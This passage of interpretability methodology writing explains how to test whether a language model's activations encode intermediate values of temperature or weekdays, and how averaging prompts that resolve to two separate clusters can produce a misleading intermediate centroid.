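A researcher who wants to interpret a curve between its centroids should write prompts for the values there. A temperature sweep in steps of ten degrees can include every whole degree. It can also include half degrees if every value has one decimal place, so that 62.0 and 62.5 have the same form. The extra values have to belong to the same variable. Clock times, for example, lay on a separate axis from weekdays in the model's activations, although they had looked like values between weekdays.

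The extra values are most useful if the researcher leaves them out when fitting the curve and then predicts where they will fall. Suppose that temperatures from 0 to 100 degrees lie evenly on a half circle of radius 1, and the researcher fits a curve to every tenth degree. The activation for 45 degrees should then be

- 0.157 from the nearest fitted centroid (40 or 50 degrees)
- 0.012 from the straight line between those two centroids
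- close to 0 from a good fitted curve.

If the real activation for 45 lies near the line or the curve, the gap between 40 and 50 contains intermediate values. If it lies at the centroid for 40 or 50, the model has grouped the temperatures. Distinguishing these cases requires the noise in the centroid for 45 to be well below 0.157, and showing that a curve predicts better than straight segments requires it to be below 0.012.

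For weekdays, this test can only confirm the order. A researcher could leave out Wednesday and predict it from the other six days, and a good prediction would show that Wednesday belongs between Tuesday and Thursday. It would not test the curve between Tuesday and Wednesday, because there is no day between them to hold out.

Steering can test the same gap if the output has a word for the value in between. The researcher can move the activation halfway from 60 to 70 degrees and have the model complete "The thermometer reads". If the model mostly answers 65, the midpoint works as an intermediate temperature, but if it splits its answers between 60 and 70, the midpoint works as a mixture of the two. This test can't distinguish the two cases for weekdays, because there is no word for a day between Wednesday and Thursday. The researcher should test both an early and a late layer and plot each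 prompt's result separately.

The separate plots matter because averages can hide abrupt changes. Wurgaft and colleagues averaged the outputs over 16 prompts for each path. If the output for every prompt switched abruptly from one day to the next, but at a different point on the path, the average would still change gradually.

Adding a phrase to a prompt can also move the activation into the gap between two sampled values, with irrelevant phrases as the control. For example, "a rather warm 60 degrees" should move the activation further towards 70 than "a rather noisy 60 degrees" does. Almost any added words will move the activation, so the comparison has to measure movement along the curve.

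### How an average creates a false intermediate

The prompts about uncertain days show how the mean of two clusters can look like an intermediate value. If Monday is at 0 degrees on a circle of radius 1, Tuesday is at 51 degrees and Wednesday at 103. The table shows where the centroid falls if the model resolves each prompt to either Monday or Wednesday, and the wording changes only how often each occurs.

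| Prompts at Monday | Prompts at Wednesday | Angle of the centroid | Distance from the centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 0° | 1.00 |
| 75% | 25% | 19° | 0.74 |
| 50% | 50% | 51° | 0.62 |
| 25% | 75% | 84° | 0.74 |
| 0% | 100% | 103° | 1.00 |

The five centroids form an orderly path from Monday to Wednesday, and the middle one points exactly at Tuesday. But every prompt is at 0 or 103 degrees, and none is within 0.78 of the middle centroid. A researcher who saw only the centroids might wrongly conclude that the model represents doubt between Monday and Wednesday as something like Tuesday.

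More prompts won't correct this error, because they only make the estimate of the false centroid more precise. Gupta and colleagues avoided it by separating the two groups of points before averaging.

The same thing can happen in a temperature sweep. If the template is "It was 30 degrees outside" and the surrounding text varies, the model may represent the value as 30°C (86°F) in half the prompts and as 30°F in the other half. If temperature lies on an evenly spaced line, the centroid will be at 58°F, a mild temperature that none of the prompts describes.

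The simplest check is to plot the individual activations. With many dimensions, a plot of two components might miss a split between two groups, but the researcher can compare the scatter around each centroid. In the weekday example, the typical distance from a prompt to its centroid is 0 at both ends, 0.68 when the prompts split 75 to 25, and 0.78 in the middle. Real prompts will have some scatter everywhere, but if the scatter grows sharply between two values and shrinks again beyond them, the centroids in between probably combine two groups. A histogram of the activations' positions along the line between the two end centroids will then show two peaks, with the average in the gap between them.
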